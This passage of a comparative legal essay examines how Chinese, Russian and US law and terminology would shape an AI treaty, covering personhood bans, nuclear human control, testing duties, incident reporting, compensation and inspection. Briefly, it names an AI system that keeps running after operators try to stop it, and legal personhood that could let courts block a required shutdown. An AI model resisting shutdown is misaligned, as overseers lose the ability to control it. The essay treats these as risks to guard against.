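A ban on AI legal personhood could change meaning in translation. An English draft would probably forbid the parties to recognise an AI system as a "legal person", but the usual Chinese and Russian equivalents, *faren* and *yuridicheskoe litso*, mean an organisation such as a company. A government could therefore comply and still register the electronic persons proposed by Guo Shaofei, which would be a new kind of legal subject alongside companies. If negotiators used the words for "legal subject" instead, the ban would also cover quasi-subjects, which an English reader might not expect.

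Under Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, authentic texts in different languages normally have equal authority. If their meanings differ and ordinary interpretation does not resolve the difference, the interpreter adopts the meaning that best reconciles the texts in light of the treaty's purpose. A court can apply this rule, but an AI agreement may not provide for a court. It would be safer to avoid terms whose meanings differ between languages and to forbid states to let an AI system hold rights or duties in its own name.

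Some Russian and Chinese jurists want to keep the option open for much stronger systems. A clause calling for a review after ten years would meet most of that concern. This is a drafting problem, and neither government appears to have an interest in refusing it.

### Human control over critical decisions

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not a treaty and includes no way to check compliance. Its assumption about responsibility, that a program cannot be the one who decides, matches US, Chinese and Russian law. Yet Russia has joined no such statement, and both Russia and the United States opposed the UN's 2025 resolution on nuclear command systems.

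The word "control" is easy to mistranslate. The Russian *kontrol'* often means checking or supervising, as an auditor does, while *upravlenie* means steering. An officer who watches a screen exercises *kontrol'* even if he cannot change anything. In Chinese, *kekong* ("controllable") often appears in the phrase *zizhu kekong*, which officials use for technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers. Because *zizhu* is also the word for "autonomous" in "autonomous weapon", a literal translator may write that China wants AI to be "autonomous and controllable". This sounds like a contradiction, but the speaker means that China should use domestic technology, such as Chinese chips.

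A treaty could solve this with definitions, for example by stating that a named official must be able to refuse the launch, have time to do so, and see the evidence. It is harder to know whether the official has a real choice. Suppose warning software reports that missiles will land in eight minutes. The president gives the launch order herself, but everything she knows about the threat comes from the software. The Lima statement covers her order but not the warning she based it on.

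The Soviet Perimeter system raises a similar doubt. By most accounts, it would have sent out launch orders after a nuclear strike had cut off the leadership, provided that a few duty officers in a bunker agreed. The officers would have made the decision, but in conditions that left them little choice.

In *Trends in Global AI Governance* (2026), Yao Xu and colleagues at Fudan University write that declaring a system under human control is not enough, because the people nominally in charge often only approve what it proposes. A government must show that the control is credible and effective. Showing this to a rival would mean revealing how its warning system works, which no nuclear power is likely to do. The obstacle is a lack of trust, and better translation will not remove it.

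### Duties on developers

If an agreement required companies to test advanced models for dangerous abilities before using them, existing national rules could miss some of those companies, because each country's rules cover different ones. China's Interim Measures cover only services offered to the public, so they might not apply to a Chinese laboratory that kept a dangerous model for internal use. The main duties in the Russian AI law fall on developers of sovereign and national models, so an American company with customers in Russia could avoid them.

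Treaties usually deal with differences between legal systems by placing obligations on states. In an agreement on advanced AI, each government would promise that anyone training a large enough model on its territory will test it. Each would choose its own way of enforcing this, so the parties would not need the same concept of a provider.

Countries in an agreement on advanced AI would need to agree on how large a model must be for the agreement to cover it. The Russian AI law's threshold is 1 billion parameters. *AI Monthly* (2026), published by the law firm Merits & Tree, describes a Chinese model of exactly that size, from a family designed to run on phones, and another, Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Under Russia's threshold, inspectors would have to check many small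 models unless they also applied the law's test of human-level performance, which is much vaguer.

The legal systems take similar positions on the defence that a machine acted by itself. Merits & Tree reads China's rules on companion apps as preventing providers from citing "autonomous machine behaviour" to reduce their responsibility, and California has barred a similar defence. Yao and colleagues also see a basic international consensus on classifying risks, evaluating models and tracing chains of responsibility, but sharp disagreement over technological sovereignty, cross-border data and supply chain security.

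A government may accept that its companies must run tests and still object when a foreign body chooses the tests or reads the results. CADE's *China’s Supreme People’s Court issues AI-generated content guidelines* reports that in July 2026 China published an international plan on AI ethics that calls on countries to develop approaches suited to their national conditions. Russia checks its sovereign models against traditional values and China tests its chatbots against socialist ones, so neither could let the other set the standard for political content. They could more easily share a test of whether a model helps someone make a nerve agent.

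Governments still have a reason to want common duties. Yao and colleagues warn that companies can train models where the rules are lax and send their users' data where privacy protections are weak, which tempts every country to lower its standards.

### Reporting incidents

Yao and colleagues think incident reporting is a good place to start because it is less politically sensitive than most alternatives. One precedent is the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which governments concluded in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident. The Soviet Union, China and the United States all joined. The convention requires states to report accidents whose radiation could harm another country, but reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. This security exemption did not prevent agreement on reporting other accidents.

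The Chinese *anquan* and the Russian *bezopasnost'* can each mean "safety" or "security", which could make an agreement on reporting AI incidents ambiguous. An English-speaking engineer would call it a safety incident if a medical chatbot recommended a fatal dose, and a security incident if spies stole the chatbot's weights. A Chinese official could call either an *anquan* incident, and might also include a chatbot calling for the overthrow of the state. If a treaty required governments to report safety incidents but exempted matters of national security, its Chinese and Russian texts would use the same noun for what governments must report and what they may withhold.

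UN translators met this problem in March 2024, when the General Assembly passed a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The Chinese title translates "safe" as *anquan* and "secure" as *kekao*, which means "reliable" and drops the idea of protection against attackers. A reporting rule should therefore define reportable events by their effects: a death, damage above a set sum, a system that kept running for an hour after its operator tried to stop it, or the theft of model weights.

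Legal doctrine also affects whether companies will report honestly. A developer's report of a defect is evidence that the developer knew about it. In Russia, where a defendant must disprove fault, the report could defeat the defence. In China, a foreign regulator's message about infringing content might count as the notice that obliges a provider to act. Under Zhou Guangquan's theory of criminal negligence, if an engineer reports a defect and changes nothing, the report is evidence of his failure to act.

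All these legal systems could copy a solution from aviation. Under an annex to the Chicago Convention of 1944, investigators of an air accident work only to prevent future accidents and do not apportion blame or liability. Courts may still hold someone liable, but in separate proceedings. Victims of AI accidents would reasonably object if a similar rule kept the logs from them. Lawmakers could protect the company's own analysis of what went wrong and leave the raw records open to the court.

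### Compensation across borders

Legal differences matter most when a victim in one country seeks compensation from a company in another. Suppose the developer in the frozen roses case had been Chinese. Under Article 1219 of the Russian Civil Code, a Russian judge starts from the law of the country where the harmful act took place, which might be China. The judge may apply Russian law instead if the developer foresaw, or should have foreseen, harm in Russia. The two laws place the burden of proof on different sides, so the outcome of a million-rouble claim could depend on whether the developer knew it had a customer in Perm.

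If the grower won, she could probably collect, because a 1992 treaty lets Russian and Chinese courts enforce each other's civil judgments. Neither country has such a treaty with the United States.

Translation can also cause misunderstandings. English lawyers often distinguish "responsibility" for breaking a rule from "liability" to pay, which can arise when nobody has broken one. The Chinese *zeren* and the Russian *otvetstvennost'* cover both. A clause that makes each state "responsible" for its developers could therefore be translated as a promise to pay for any harm they cause. Negotiators can prevent this by stating who must pay and under what conditions.

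States have reached agreement despite larger differences in doctrine. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, an airline must pay for a passenger's death or injury in an accident on an international flight, whether or not it was at fault, up to a limit that is now a little over $200,000. Above that limit, the airline can avoid liability by proving that it was not negligent. One article thus combines strict liability with presumed fault, and Russia, China, the United States and the EU have all joined the convention. A similar rule for AI agents would suit the grower, and it would suit developers because they would know in advance what they owed.

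Doctrine is therefore a real obstacle to shared compensation rules, but governments can overcome it when they want to. It is less certain that they will want to. Article 1237 of China's Civil Code makes the operator of a nuclear plant strictly liable, much as the international conventions on nuclear accidents do, yet China has joined none of those conventions. It had no doctrinal reason to stay out, so it presumably did so because of money and control. Both would matter greatly to any country that expects to export more AI than it imports.

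Legal differences are less of a problem for contracts between businesses. Since 2014, Russia has been a party to a UN convention on electronic communications, under which a contract cannot be voided merely because no human reviewed what the programs involved did. China signed it in 2006 but has not ratified it. When drafting the convention, UNCITRAL's experts preferred the term "automated message system" to "electronic agent" because ordinary agency law does not fit software. That was a sensible choice, given the double meaning of the Russian word *agent*. Some Chinese texts create a similar ambiguity by using *daili*, the word for legal representation, for AI agents.

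### Inspection

The pessimists' argument is strongest about inspections. Treating a model as a legal object does not hinder them, since an object has no privacy rights. An inspector needs the state's consent and access to the company's property, as at a chemical plant. If the model were a legal subject, its lawyer might object to the search on privacy grounds.

A dispute over *kontrol'* arose in 1961, when American and Soviet negotiators agreed on principles for disarmament but not on what inspectors could see. The Americans wanted inspectors to check the weapons each side kept as well as those it destroyed. The Soviet envoy, Valerian Zorin, answered that Moscow accepted *kontrol'* over disarmament but not over armaments. He regarded the latter as legalised spying. Both sides understood the word by then, but they disagreed about what each should be allowed to learn about the other's weapons.

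AI would revive the dispute. To confirm that a company has cancelled a training run, an inspector must look at its computers and may see the models it has kept. For some uses, Russia allows only models that run in Russian-owned data centres in Russia. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. American laboratories guard their models as trade secrets, and the US government treats some of their work as a security matter.

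The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that governments can sometimes accept intrusive inspections. Russia, China and the United States have all joined it. A member may demand an inspection of a suspect site in another member state, and the host may cover equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. But no member has ever demanded such an inspection, perhaps because each fears facing a similar demand in return.

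Yao and colleagues suggest a more modest approach they call "interface" cooperation. Countries would keep their own rules but agree on data formats, tools for evaluating models, and technical standards that let systems work together. Laboratories in each country could then run the same test and exchange the results. A rival would still have to trust that the model tested was the one actually in use. This approach might be enough for testing whether a model gives dangerous medical advice, where nobody gains much by lying, but it would not be enough for a limit on military AI, which neither the Shanghai agreement nor the Council of Europe's treaty covers.

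### If one state recognised AI as a legal subject

So far no government recognizes AI systems as legal persons, but one could decide to. Suppose a small country opens a register of electronic persons to earn fees, much as some countries register ships for foreign owners. An AI trading agent on the register holds a bank account and sues a Shanghai company over an unpaid bill.

Under Article 8 of China's 2010 statute on conflicts of laws, a Chinese judge would classify the relationship by Chinese law, which does not recognize the AI agent as a legal subject. She would therefore probably refuse to hear it as a claimant. A Russian judge would have a little more discretion. Article 1187 of the Russian Civil Code lets him consult foreign law on a concept that does not exist in Russian law, but under Article 1193 he can reject a result that plainly conflicts with the foundations of Russian public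 order.

If its home country lets it own shares, the agent has the simpler option of owning a company there and having the company sue. Under Chinese law, a foreign company's capacity depends on where it is registered, and the judge has no general reason to ask who the shareholders are. Other countries would thus be dealing with an AI system's business while their codes still classed the system as a thing. Banks in Russia and China must identify the humans who ultimately own or control a corporate client. This would catch some of these companies, although the people who wrote the rules assumed that such a human would always exist.

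Victims would be affected less. If a robot registered abroad knocked down a pedestrian in Moscow, she could still use Russian law to sue the company that ran it. The company might argue that the robot was its own keeper, but a Russian court would first have to accept the robot's foreign status. Victims would be at greater risk where the only assets are in the country that registered the robot and that country's courts protect the people behind it.

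Recognition could do the most damage to clauses on inspection and shutdown. A country that gave an AI system the right not to be deleted might find its own courts blocking a shutdown that a treaty required. The country would be in breach, because Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars a state from using its internal law to justify breaking a treaty, but the system would still be running. The country might also protest if foreign police deleted a copy of a system on its register, as governments sometimes do when another state seizes a company's property. The other state would answer that it had destroyed a program and owed, at most, its price.

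If electronic persons attracted investment, neighbouring countries might copy the register to compete for it, just as countries now compete for company registrations. Russia and China could refuse to recognise any electronic persons, though their exporters might ask for an exception once large customers traded through them.

For these reasons, a ban on personhood would be more useful to other states than the present consensus suggests. Governments that could not agree on a permanent ban could make a narrower promise not to use an AI system's status under their own laws as a reason to refuse an inspection, a shutdown or a claim for damages. They would not have to settle whether a machine can be a legal subject. The promise would bind only the governments that made it, and a country that sold registrations would have good reason not to make it.
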